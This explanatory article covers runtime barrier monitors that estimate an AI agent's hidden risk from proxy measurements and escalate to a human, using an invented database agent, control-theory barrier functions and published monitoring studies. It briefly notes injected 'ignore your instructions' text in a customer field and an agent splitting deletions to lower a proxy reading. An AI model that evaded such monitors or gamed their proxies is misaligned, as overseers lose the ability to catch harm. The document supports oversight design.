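# Runtime monitors that estimate a hidden risk from proxy measurements and call in a human

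## How a barrier monitor works

A barrier monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system, estimates how far the system is from an unacceptable level of some risk, and calls in a human when that distance gets too small. It is used for risks that can't be measured directly, such as the probability that the AI system will do serious damage in the next few minutes. The monitor infers that probability from things it can measure.

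AI agents are the obvious candidates for such monitoring. These are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Approving every step would take all of a person's time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once the chains of action grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes the approval gate, where risky actions pause until a person reviews them, as the standard safety pattern for agents. A person or system still has to decide which moments are risky enough, and a barrier monitor does this with a numerical estimate of the risk.

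### An invented example: the database agent

In this invented example, an AI agent maintains a firm's customer database by merging duplicate records, correcting addresses and deleting customers' records when they ask. It works in windows of 50 database commands, called steps, and completes 10,000 windows a day. The firm could repair most mistakes the agent might make, but it worries that the agent will destroy data that no backup can restore.

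The hidden risk, *r*, is the probability of this happening within a window if the agent carries on and nobody steps in. It is hidden because nobody can observe it while the system runs. The 50 steps are also the horizon, the stretch ahead over which the firm counts the risk. The firm tolerates an *r* of at most 1%.

If the risk in a single window exceeds one percent, the firm does not want the agent to continue without a person. That limit is reasonable only because nearly all windows should be far below it. For example, an agent that only reads records in a window can hardly destroy any. If every window were at the limit, the firm would lose data in about 100 windows a day.

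### The loop

The monitor reads its proxies in the first few steps of a window, while the agent keeps working. A proxy is a signal that the monitor can measure during operation and use to infer the hidden risk. For the invented agent, the proxies might be the number of records that the queued commands would change and the age of the newest backup that has passed a restore test. Both are related to irreversible loss, but neither measures it directly. For example, a command that changes two million records may only add an empty column, while one that changes a single record may delete the last copy of a contract.

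The monitor uses the proxies to compute the barrier, a number that is positive inside the tolerated limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the barrier is the limit minus the risk. If the limit is 1%, an *r* of 0.1% leaves a margin of 0.9 percentage points, and an *r* of 3% puts the window 2 points over. Because the monitor has only proxies, the result is a barrier estimate with some uncertainty.

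The monitor then compares the estimate with a critical value, which is set somewhat above zero to allow for error and delay. Because estimates are imperfect, a window with an estimate just above zero may already be over the limit. Intervention also takes time, so it can come too late even if the limit has not yet been crossed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The hypothetical database agent is in the same position once it has issued a bulk deletion that will finish before anyone opens the alert.

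The agent keeps working unless the estimate falls below the critical value. If it does, the monitor escalates the case to a human with the authority to stop, change or approve what the agent is doing. Until that person answers, the agent takes a default action, in this case pausing.

Either way, the monitor records what it measured, estimated and decided, and what the human did. An outsider can later use this audit trail to reconstruct the case, but the trail does not prevent harm by itself. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes, in discussing audit logs in cloud computing, that by the time an alert about deleted backups reaches the operator, the data is gone.

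### Why nobody can read the risk off directly

A barrier monitor uses proxies because watching for the harm itself, though simpler, would show only whether it occurred in a given window, not its probability *r*. A window exactly at the invented firm's limit ends without loss 99 times out of 100, and from the outside it then looks the same as a window with no risk. To learn the risk from outcomes, the firm would need many windows of the same kind, including a fair number that ended in the disasters it is trying to avoid.

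People also tend to discover the harm late. Nobody may notice that a customer's order history is missing until the customer disputes a bill months later. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, describes a similar delay in physical tasks, where an early error in perception or planning may become apparent only after contact has occurred or fewer options for recovery remain.

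When a reviewer stops a window that the monitor escalated, the firm can't see whether that window would have led to a loss. Suppose the invented monitor escalates 100 windows, the reviewer stops all of them, and the firm loses no data. Every window may have been heading for a loss. They may all have been right at the 1% limit, in which case the reviewer prevented one loss on average. Or the monitor may have picked harmless windows at random. The record would look the same in each case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the wider point that an absence of recorded harm may come from limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck. So the firm has to check its proxies somewhere it can let harm happen, such as a copy of the database.

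A monitor's risk estimates should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often harm occurs. If the monitor puts 1,000 windows at a risk of 0.5% each, about five of them should end in a loss when nobody intervenes. If 50 do, the monitor is underestimating the risk tenfold.

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is escalating when the barrier was sound, and a miss, which is failing to escalate when it was not. Both are defined by the risk in the window, whether or not a loss follows. If the invented monitor stays silent in a window with an *r* of 3%, that is a miss, even though 97 in 100 such windows end without a loss. A loss in a window with an *r* of 0.2% is bad luck rather than a miss, because the risk was within the limit the firm chose.

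*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that the most serious failures in safety-critical work are silent omissions rather than false positives. This is clearly true for a single window, where a miss can lose data permanently and a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes. It is less clear over a whole day, because false alarms accumulate. If the invented monitor escalated one in every hundred sound windows, the firm's staff would receive about 100 needless cases daily. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* warns that operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour begin to approve carelessly, so false alarms can lead to losses too.

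### Three meanings of "safety barrier"

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a barrier is a function that takes the system's state, such as positions and speeds, and returns a number that must not fall below zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, where the number is the distance between them minus 30. This number can still be above zero when the aircraft are closing too fast to turn away in time. A barrier function in the strict sense is therefore zero or above only in states from which a controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

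Researchers now train neural networks to serve as barrier functions and check them during operation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies this method to systems including a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The check evaluates the barrier once per step, which takes 0.42 milliseconds on the arm. No fault-free run set off an alarm. When the stop is switched on, an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes, which leaves the task unfinished. With the stop off, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe set.

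People in industrial safety use "barrier" differently, to mean a defence. Sklet (2006) surveyed the usage in *Safety barriers*, found no definition common to all sectors, and proposed that barriers are all physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events or accidents. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority takes a similar view in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), where technical, organisational and operational elements work together in a barrier. Examples are the sensors that measure the pressure in a well and the drillers who act on a loss of control. In this sense, a backup is a barrier, and so is a barrier monitor together with its reviewer.

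Finally, physicists use "barrier" for a resistance that a disturbance must overcome. They picture a system as a ball in a hollow, separated from the next hollow by a ridge. *Analytic exploration of safe basins in a benchmark problem of forced escape* (2021) traces the study of such escapes to work by Kramers about eighty years earlier. Kramers' law, as restated in *Cohomological Obstructions to Global Counterfactuals* (2026), says that the chance of escape falls exponentially with the height of the ridge relative to the strength of the noise. With the noise unchanged, doubling the height turns a factor of 1% into one of 0.01%. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies the picture to AI, describing a system that stays in a safe state until some parameter passes a critical value and then jumps out of it.

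From here on, "barrier" means a number that expresses a safety margin. The term has a similar meaning in control theory, where the number is computed from a state that sensors can measure and, under the right conditions, supports a proof that the system will stay safe. The barrier here is computed from an estimated probability and comes with no such proof.

### Where the idea comes from

Runtime assurance pairs a main controller that nobody can fully verify with a monitor and a simpler backup that takes over when necessary. The main controller may be a pilot or a neural network, since the monitor does not depend on how the controller works inside. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial on runtime assurance with an example from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000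 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called three times over the radio for the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Simplex is the best-known design of this kind. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to twenty years earlier. Its decision module switches to the backup when the system could leave its safety region before the next check. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a smaller recovery region inside the safety region, made up of the states from which the backup can always regain control. A barrier monitor's critical value plays the same role as the boundary of the recovery region.

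An AI agent's fallback is often a person, who is slower than an autopilot but can tell whether the customer really wanted the account deleted. Spielberg and Azaria (2021) proposed an early version of this arrangement in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, in which the agent asks its operator's permission only for critical actions. An action's criticality is a number from 0 to 1 that measures its potential harm. They chose potential harm because judging actual harm might take as much intelligence as aligning the agent with human values. Their measure may therefore score adding detergent to the laundry as high as adding it to the salad, because detergent is dangerous. They accepted false alarms like this one in order to have few misses.

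Spielberg and Azaria also suggested how to set the threshold. Several people vote on whether they would want to be asked about each action in a collection, and the threshold is set as high as possible while 95% of the actions that need permission still score above it. They presented no working model. Their proposal also scores a command by its wording, so "Delete the old table" would get the same score with or without a tested backup. For the invented firm, that difference accounts for nearly all of *r*.

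*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the idea to a running system, an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider. Over 100 episodes, the agent's safety margins, computed from a proxy for criticality, tended to shrink as it approached destruction, and they were far below their average in the last few steps. This is encouraging for the use of proxies, but the owner of a customer database can't collect examples of failure as freely as an experimenter can in a game.

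### What a monitor's designer has to write down

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) recommend that operators of autonomous systems organise monitoring as a loop of signal, trigger, action and authority. The signals include the remaining margin before a safety limit and the rate of events that precede near misses. Responses escalate: a breach of a hard threshold narrows what the system may do, persistent breaches switch it to a conservative policy, and sustained high risk requires human authorisation before the system commits to any action. The researchers recommend setting thresholds to balance missed detections, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload, and logging the state, trigger, action and reason for each escalation. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the loop.

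*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a more demanding list of five things to specify for each monitored condition. The list was written for robots, but it applies easily to the invented database agent.

| To specify | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| The assumption or constraint under watch | *r* is at most 1% in any window of 50 steps |
| The signal and how often it updates | The proxies, read once per window |
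| The threshold or decision rule | Escalate when the barrier estimate is below the critical value |
| The response and its deadline | Pause the agent before its next command that changes data |
| The authority that confirms or resolves the event | The database administrator on duty |

The deadline is easy to forget, but without it the rest can be worthless, because the monitor may detect the risk too late for a safe intervention. The first row is the hardest to fill in. An entry such as "no risky actions" specifies very little, because people can disagree about which actions are risky. When Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions chosen to be difficult, their agreement on which were risky was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

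## Stating the hidden risk as a barrier

The invented firm has to choose a form for the barrier before it can apply its 1% limit on *r*. Researchers have built barriers from a distance, a probability, a resistance to disturbance, or a capacity minus a bound on unobserved risk. Each form requires different knowledge of the system, and much of that knowledge is missing for an AI agent.

### Distance from the unsafe states

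The oldest form is the barrier function of control theory, written *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe and negative when *x* is unsafe. For the two aircraft in formation, *h* is the distance between them minus 30 metres. Knowing that they will stay safe also requires a condition on how *h* changes.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces that condition to Nagumo in the 1940s. He showed that a system that starts among the safe states stays there if and only if *h* never decreases at points where it equals zero, provided that *h* is smooth and its slope is not zero at the boundary. To become negative, *h* would have to pass through zero, and it cannot decrease there.

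Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used this idea to prove a system safe without computing every path it might take. They look for a function, which they call a barrier certificate, that meets three conditions. Their sign is the reverse of the one used here, so positive means unsafe:

- The function is positive on every unsafe state.
- It is zero or below on every state in which the system may start.
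- Wherever it equals zero, it does not increase, whatever disturbance acts on the system.

The proof is short. The function starts at zero or below on every run, and the third condition stops it from ever becoming positive, so no run can reach an unsafe state. A single function therefore proves safety for infinitely many runs, but Prajna and Jadbabaie admit that finding one is generally not easy. Their practical method works for systems described by polynomials.

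A certificate proves something about a system whose behaviour is already fixed. A control barrier function is for a system with a controller that can still choose what to do. Nagumo's condition places no demand on the controller until the system reaches the boundary, when it may be moving too fast to stop. The newer condition applies throughout the safe set and reads

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose α(*h*) is simply *h* per second. Two aircraft 40 metres apart have an *h* of 10 and may close at up to 10 metres per second. At 31 metres they may close at only 1 metre per second. Under this rule, *h* shrinks no faster than e^(−*t*), with *t* in seconds, so it never reaches zero.

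Ames and colleagues state the main theorem: if every state has an available control that satisfies the condition, then any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such a control keeps the system in the safe set. It also steers the system back if noise has pushed it out. A filter can therefore supervise the main controller lightly, passing its commands through unchanged until one would break the condition and then making the smallest correction that satisfies it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) still defines the safe set as the states where *h* is at least zero.

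All of this depends on an equation that describes how the state changes. Aircraft have such an equation, but a language model agent does not, because its next command depends on whatever text it has just read. The invented firm could still use a distance for part of its problem. It might let the agent delete at most 500 records between two tested backups, with *h* equal to 500 minus the number deleted so far. The monitor can count how much each command would lower *h* and block any command that would take it below zero. This guarantees a limit on the number of deletions but not on *r*, because deleting a single contract may be the disaster even though deleting 500 duplicates may do no harm.

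*Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) uses a certificate to compute an upper bound on the probability that a randomly disturbed system reaches an unsafe state. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* covers both this case and the worst case. Gambling gives a simple example of such a bound. Someone who starts with one cent and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a dollar, because otherwise the average outcome would exceed one cent. Similarly, if a function is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise on average as the system runs, then its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Showing that the function does not rise on average again requires a model of how the system moves.

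### Probability of harm

If nobody can write that model down, it may be possible to learn one from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The method has four steps.

1. **Describe the state with yes-or-no statements.** One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The statements are that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that the allowed time has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, and a domain expert marks which states are unsafe.
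2. **Count the transitions.** The monitor's builders run the agent repeatedly and count how often it moves from each state to each other state. In the example, the agent moved from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%.
3. **Smooth the counts.** They add one to the count of every transition that could occur, so that a move nobody has yet seen does not get a probability of zero. Transitions that the rules of the domain exclude stay at zero.
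4. **Compute the probability of staying safe.** For each state, a program works out the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state. During operation, the monitor looks up this value for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

The last step can reveal a risk that no single step shows. Suppose the invented database agent is deleting records without a fresh backup. At each step it has a 0.1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable and a 10% chance of finishing the deletions. The chance that it destroys something before it finishes is 0.1 / (0.1 + 10), or just under 1%, which is nearly all the risk the firm tolerates for a window.

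Wang and Wei tested the method on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They learned each Markov chain from 30 simulated runs. Some of the traffic laws set deadlines, such as stopping within 10 seconds of a yellow light at a stop line. A Markov chain uses only its current state, which did not record when the light changed, so they added a countdown to the state and treated the countdown's expiry as the unsafe state.

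The monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The warning's lead time and the number of false alarms on runs that stayed safe both depended heavily on θ.

| Monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe is below | Average warning, shortest to longest scenario | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
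| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also flagged every safe run, so an alarm at that setting carries no information. At the setting without false alarms, four of the seven warnings came at least six seconds ahead and the other three less than a second ahead. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, is too short to be useful because one check takes the monitor about 0.1 seconds.

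At that setting, the monitor intervenes only when it estimates the chance of a violation at above 70%. The invented firm wants to act at 1%, a threshold at which this driving monitor would have stopped every run. One plausible reason is that Wang and Wei learned the chains from scenarios chosen to produce violations, so danger looked more common than it is in ordinary traffic. If so, the monitor's estimates can still rank moments by danger, but they don't measure how often harm occurs on the road.

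Wang and Wei also compared their monitor with REDriver, an earlier system whose barrier is the distance between the car's signals and a rule violation. This distance mixes metres with kilometres per hour, so a given threshold means different things for different rules, whereas a probability means the same thing for every rule. At its two lower thresholds, REDriver gave no advance warning in the yellow-light scenario or in one red-light scenario, where the Markov chain gave 15.84 and 13.41 seconds respectively. At its highest threshold, REDriver also gave 15.84 seconds in the yellow-light scenario, but only 3.30 seconds in the red-light one. Without REDriver's false-alarm rates at the same thresholds, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the form of the barrier.

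The household tests used a language model agent, GPT-4o-mini, and tried two responses to an alarm, neither of which involved a person. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the monitor ended the task as soon as the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.07% of cases and completed 47.74% of its tasks. This was better on both measures than ending tasks at a threshold of 0.5, which gave 21.35% unsafe behaviour and 41.14% completion. The response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as the barrier.

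The method's main weakness for rare harm is the amount of data it needs. Wang and Wei calculate how many runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth. Driving would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, and household tasks between 530 and about 100,000. They used 30, and say they aimed for useful warnings rather than certified estimates. Even an estimate with that guarantee would be far too imprecise for the invented firm, because a ten-point error is ten times the firm's limit. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a three in four chance that it won't occur in 30 runs.

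Smoothing does not solve this problem. Suppose the agent has visited a state with three possible successors ten times and has never moved to the unsafe one. The added counts give that move a probability of 1 in 13, or nearly 8%. The agent would have to visit the state about 100 times before smoothing alone stopped pushing the estimate over the firm's limit. Wang and Wei dropped smoothing for driving because its stronger guarantee would have required an impractical number of runs. Without smoothing, the chain assigns zero probability to any move that has not been observed, so it can understate the risk.

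A Markov chain also keeps no record of how the system reached its current state. An agent that has just begun a cleanup and one that misread its instructions an hour ago may match on every true-or-false statement used to define the states, which puts them in the same state. Wang and Wei note that their guarantees do not cover a poor choice of statements. The designer can add more statements, but each can double the number of states, and every state needs its own data. This approach suits a system that does similar tasks many times, has a modest number of relevant conditions, and can fail safely in a simulator.

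### Resistance to disturbance

Some harm comes from outside pressure, such as text in a customer's address field telling the example agent to ignore its instructions. Thousands of such attempts may fail before one works. In these cases, the barrier can represent how hard it is to make the system misbehave.

As in Kramers' law, the chance of escape falls exponentially with the barrier. Let *R* be the resistance, defined so that one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−*R*). Over *n* attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most the sum of the separate chances, *n*e^(−*R*). If the total may not exceed *p*, it is enough that

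*n*e^(−*R*) ≤ *p*, which means *R* ≥ ln(*n*/*p*).

For 1,000 attempts and a tolerated total of 1%, *R* must be at least ln(100,000), or about 11.5. When success is this rare and the attempts are independent, the sum is almost equal to the exact probability, so *R* could not be much lower. If each of the 50 steps in the invented agent's window exposes it to one attempt, a 1% limit requires an *R* of at least ln(5,000), or about 8.5. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten raises the required *R* by only 2.3.

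That small increase makes the formula look easier to satisfy than it is. An *R* of 8.5 means that one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the firm would have to make about 15,000 representative attempts on a copy of the system and see none succeed. Those attempts would stop being representative once an attacker learned from failures.

Working out the barrier's height by inspecting the system takes less effort, but the answer can be far off, as Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) show in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Grokking is the sudden improvement of a neural network on new data long after its learning has seemed to stall. They propose that the network is stuck in a poor solution until the randomness of training moves it out. In one experiment, a small network that started from random values found the better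 solution after about 10 passes through the training data, while one deliberately placed in the poor solution took about 5,500.

They then measured the barrier in two ways. Along the easiest path out of the poor solution, the training error rises by only 0.003. To find the barrier that governs escape in practice, they varied the learning rate, which changes the strength of the noise, and recorded how long the network stayed stuck. The logarithm of the escape time followed a straight line, as Kramers' law predicts, and the slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05.

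The barrier that governed escape was thus about fifty times the one along the easiest path. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the network's 170 parameters. The easiest path follows a single direction, but noise pushes the network in all directions and seldom along that path. These networks were linear and tiny, so there is no reason to assume the factor of fifty holds elsewhere. The error was also on the safe side, because the network was harder to dislodge than the easiest path suggested. In a system with many separate exits, the error could go the other way, since each exit adds its own chance of escape. It is safer to infer resistance from observed escapes.

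With language models, people can also disagree about what counts as an escape. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps and inserted text during the loop. Kaplanski measured the barrier as the number of tokens, or word fragments, needed to change where the loop ended up. With about 40 inserted tokens, half the runs ended somewhere different from an undisturbed run with the same starting text. But two such undisturbed runs also ended in different places about 35% of the time.

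Kaplanski therefore also counted only runs that the inserted text had knocked out of their original pattern and that were still outside it at the end. When the model could see the full history, about 400 tokens of inserted text did this in half the runs, and roughly 1,500 made half of them settle in the particular new pattern they had been pushed into. When the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, neither result reached half the runs at any dose tested, up to 400 tokens. The barrier thus depends on both the model and its memory settings, and has to be measured again if those settings change. Kaplanski's patterns are also groups of similar texts rather than safe and harmful behaviour, so the invented firm would have to define escape as the agent issuing a destructive command.

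Resistance is a sensible form when the disturbances are known, can be counted and can be repeated in a test, but it does not cover an agent that deletes the wrong table on its own initiative.

### Capacity minus a bound on unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, try to cover several sources of risk at once. Their rule allows an action only when

capacity ≥ estimated bound on unobserved risk + safety margin.

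Capacity is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, given the available evidence. The bound on unobserved risk is the sum of three terms. The first measures how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from a reference period. The second measures whether its decisions treat groups of people differently. The third covers sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination. An example is five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold.

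The subtraction makes sense only if both sides are in the same units, and it is not obvious how an agent's competence and a difference between customer groups could be. Marín and Chaudhary describe the rule as a design principle rather than a theorem. They also acknowledge that the three terms may not cover every kind of failure, such as deceptive behaviour by the agent.

In operation, they summarise the agent's condition in a Viability Index, which they do not claim equals capacity minus unobserved risk. The index is a weighted average of three margins, with weights of 0.5 for safety (here meaning behavioural drift), 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for stability. Each margin is the limit minus the measured value, divided by the limit. A margin of 1 is the best possible, 0 is at the limit, and a negative margin is a breach. Margins below −1 are raised to −1 before averaging. Their implementation,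 RiskGate, can learn some of its limits during operation. Suspicious sequences have a separate check and do not enter the index.

An average can hide a breach. Suppose the safety margin is −0.1 and the other two are 0.9. The index is

0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40.

Marín and Chaudhary's guide to the index labels positive values healthy, but in this case the index is positive even though the drift is 10% over its limit. With the other margins at 0.9, the drift would have to reach 1.9 times its limit before the index fell to zero. Violations of the other two constraints are even easier to miss. If stability collapses completely while safety and fairness stay at 0.9, the index is still 0.52. If only fairness collapses, the index is 0.33.

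The forecast built on the index has the same defect. The software fits a straight line to the last 50 values and, if the line slopes down, computes when it will reach zero. Suppose the safety margin is now 0.5 and falls by 0.02 at each evaluation, while the other two margins stay at 0.9. The index is 0.70 and falls by 0.01 each time, so the software forecasts 70 evaluations until it reaches zero, but the agent will breach the safety limit after 25.

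Marín and Chaudhary prove an inequality that implies the index reaches zero at the same time as the first breach or later. They call the forecast conservative for this reason, but a conservative warning should err on the early side, and theirs can come after the event it is meant to predict. They also note that a straight line overestimates the time left when a decline is speeding up, which also makes the warning late. Their software has a diagnostic that flags strong curvature, but it runs only on request.

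They reply that the index describes the condition of the whole system and was never meant to catch the breach of a single constraint. A separate check does that by classifying each constraint by its own margin and taking the worst result. This answers the objection as far as detection goes. In the example just given, the separate check would classify safety as near its limit once the margin fell to 0.3, after 10 evaluations and 15 evaluations before the breach. But then the separate check serves as the barrier, while the index still shows a reassuring number. Basing the index on the smallest margin instead of the average would remove the conflict, and each margin could have its own forecast.

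Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative evaluation to later work. They offer worked examples and argue that their mechanisms cover published types of agent failure, which is weaker evidence than Wang and Wei's simulations provide. Marín and Chaudhary's list of risk sources can still help a designer decide what to measure, but a monitor that escalates based on a single number needs stronger evidence.

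### How far ahead to look

Any probability of harm means little without a time horizon. If the invented agent has a 1% risk in each window of 50 steps, its risk over ten windows is nearly 10%. Over an unlimited horizon, any steady risk brings the probability of harm close to 100%, so the monitor would have to escalate every case. With a very short horizon, the estimate may stay low until it is too late for anyone to act.

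In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) compared prediction horizons for a monitor in simulated motorway traffic. A planner sometimes gave the car faulty commands, such as one that would make it miss a required checkpoint. Before the car carried out a command, the monitor predicted the next few steps and switched to a cautious fallback if any predicted state was unsafe or made the mission impossible. Tsai and Hariri also ran the monitor without faults to see how often it rejected a good command.

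| Horizon in steps | Missions completed, with faults | Faults detected | Fallbacks, with faults | Good commands rejected, no faults | Missions completed, no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 16.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 15.36 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 5.19 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 5.52 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 5.46 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

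The clearest difference is between horizons of two and four steps. With a horizon of one or two steps, the monitor detected nearly all faults and used the fallback about three times as often, but the car completed only about half its missions. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor reacts too late with such short horizons.

They recommend a horizon of four steps as the best balance of mission success, fallbacks, false rejections and running cost, but their own results are better overall with eight. Eight steps gives fewer false rejections, a lower cost score (0.75 against 0.85), and more completed missions, though only slightly more when there are faults. It also needs fewer fallbacks without faults (0.33 against 1.50), but marginally more with them. Four steps is better at detecting faults, which is not among the criteria they name.

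Neither choice is well supported, because the fault-free results are erratic. False rejections rise to 0.11 at six steps, then drop to 0.02 at eight for no obvious reason. The completion rates of 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00 match four, five and six successes out of six, so each may come from very few runs. The experiment supports looking more than two steps ahead on this task, but not any particular number of steps.

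A designer can choose the horizon by working backwards from the response. It has to be longer than the time the monitor needs to detect the danger and stop the system, and it should also cover the delay between an action and its irreversible effect. Suppose the invented agent schedules a nightly job that purges old records. The window ends within minutes, but the records disappear after midnight. The firm should assign the loss to the window in which the agent created the job, if nobody would otherwise have stepped in. The 50 steps then limit which actions the monitor has to judge, and delayed losses still count.

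### The barrier for the database agent

The invented firm has no equation for its agent's behaviour, and it worries about the agent's own mistakes as well as outside attacks. It therefore uses the probability form. Limit minus risk would be the simplest version, but it makes very different windows look alike. A window with an *r* of 0.01% would have a margin of 0.99 percentage points and one with an *r* of 0.1% a margin of 0.90, although the second is ten times as risky. The firm uses a logarithm instead:

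*B* = log₁₀(1% / *r*).

| Risk in the window, *r* | Barrier, *B* |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | −1 |

Each unit of *B* is a factor of ten in risk. This scale suits monitors because their estimates are likely to be wrong by some factor. If a monitor underestimates *r* by half, *B* comes out 0.3 too high, whether the true risk is 0.02% or 2%. For an agent that faces one attempt per step, *B* is roughly (*R* − 8.5)/2.3, where *R* is the agent's resistance and 8.5 is the required resistance.

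One drawback of the logarithm is that the firm cannot average *B* over many windows. If half the windows have a *B* of 1 and half have a *B* of −1, the average is 0, which looks as if the agent were exactly at the limit, but its average risk is about 5%, five times the limit. To describe a whole day, the firm has to average *r* first and then convert the result, which here gives a *B* of −0.7.

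## Choosing a proxy and testing that it tracks the risk

To compute *B*, the invented firm has to infer *r* from proxies. A usable proxy must change with the hidden risk, keep doing so in the conditions where the agent works, and change early enough for someone to act.

The number of records the queued commands would change only partly meets the first requirement, because it doesn't account for backups. The firm therefore considers it together with the age of the newest tested backup.

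A proxy can also track the risk well in tests but less well in use. Suppose the test copy of the database has no nightly backup job. Every large deletion there runs without a fresh backup, so the number of records deleted is enough to predict losses very well. In the live system, where backups run every night, the same number is a much weaker predictor of losses.

Some accurate proxies can only be measured too late. The number of records an agent has already deleted tracks the damage closely, but by then the monitor can't prevent that damage. Counting the records that queued commands would delete is more useful if the monitor can pause the agent before those commands run.

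### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. They may measure blood pressure or tumour size instead of counting deaths. They call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did. Investigators first gave each patient drugs until one suppressed the extra beats. The patients who responded were then randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo. So the drug was already known to improve the proxy in every patient they compared.

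Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, the cause of death the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Extra beats really did predict death in untreated patients. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats could not show. Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), had proposed a criterion that excludes such proxies. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this is that, once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

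P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy).

In CAST this condition failed badly. Patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats than patients on placebo, and more of them died.

If a monitor reads its proxy without trying to change it, the proxy only has to predict the risk. Doctors could still use extra heartbeats to identify high-risk patients, even though suppressing the beats did not help. Prentice's condition matters when something changes the proxy without changing the risk. For example, the invented firm might tell its agent to change fewer records per command, and the agent might then split one deletion of 10,000 records into 100 deletions of 100. The reading for each command would fall while the risk stayed the same, so the proxy would no longer be valid.

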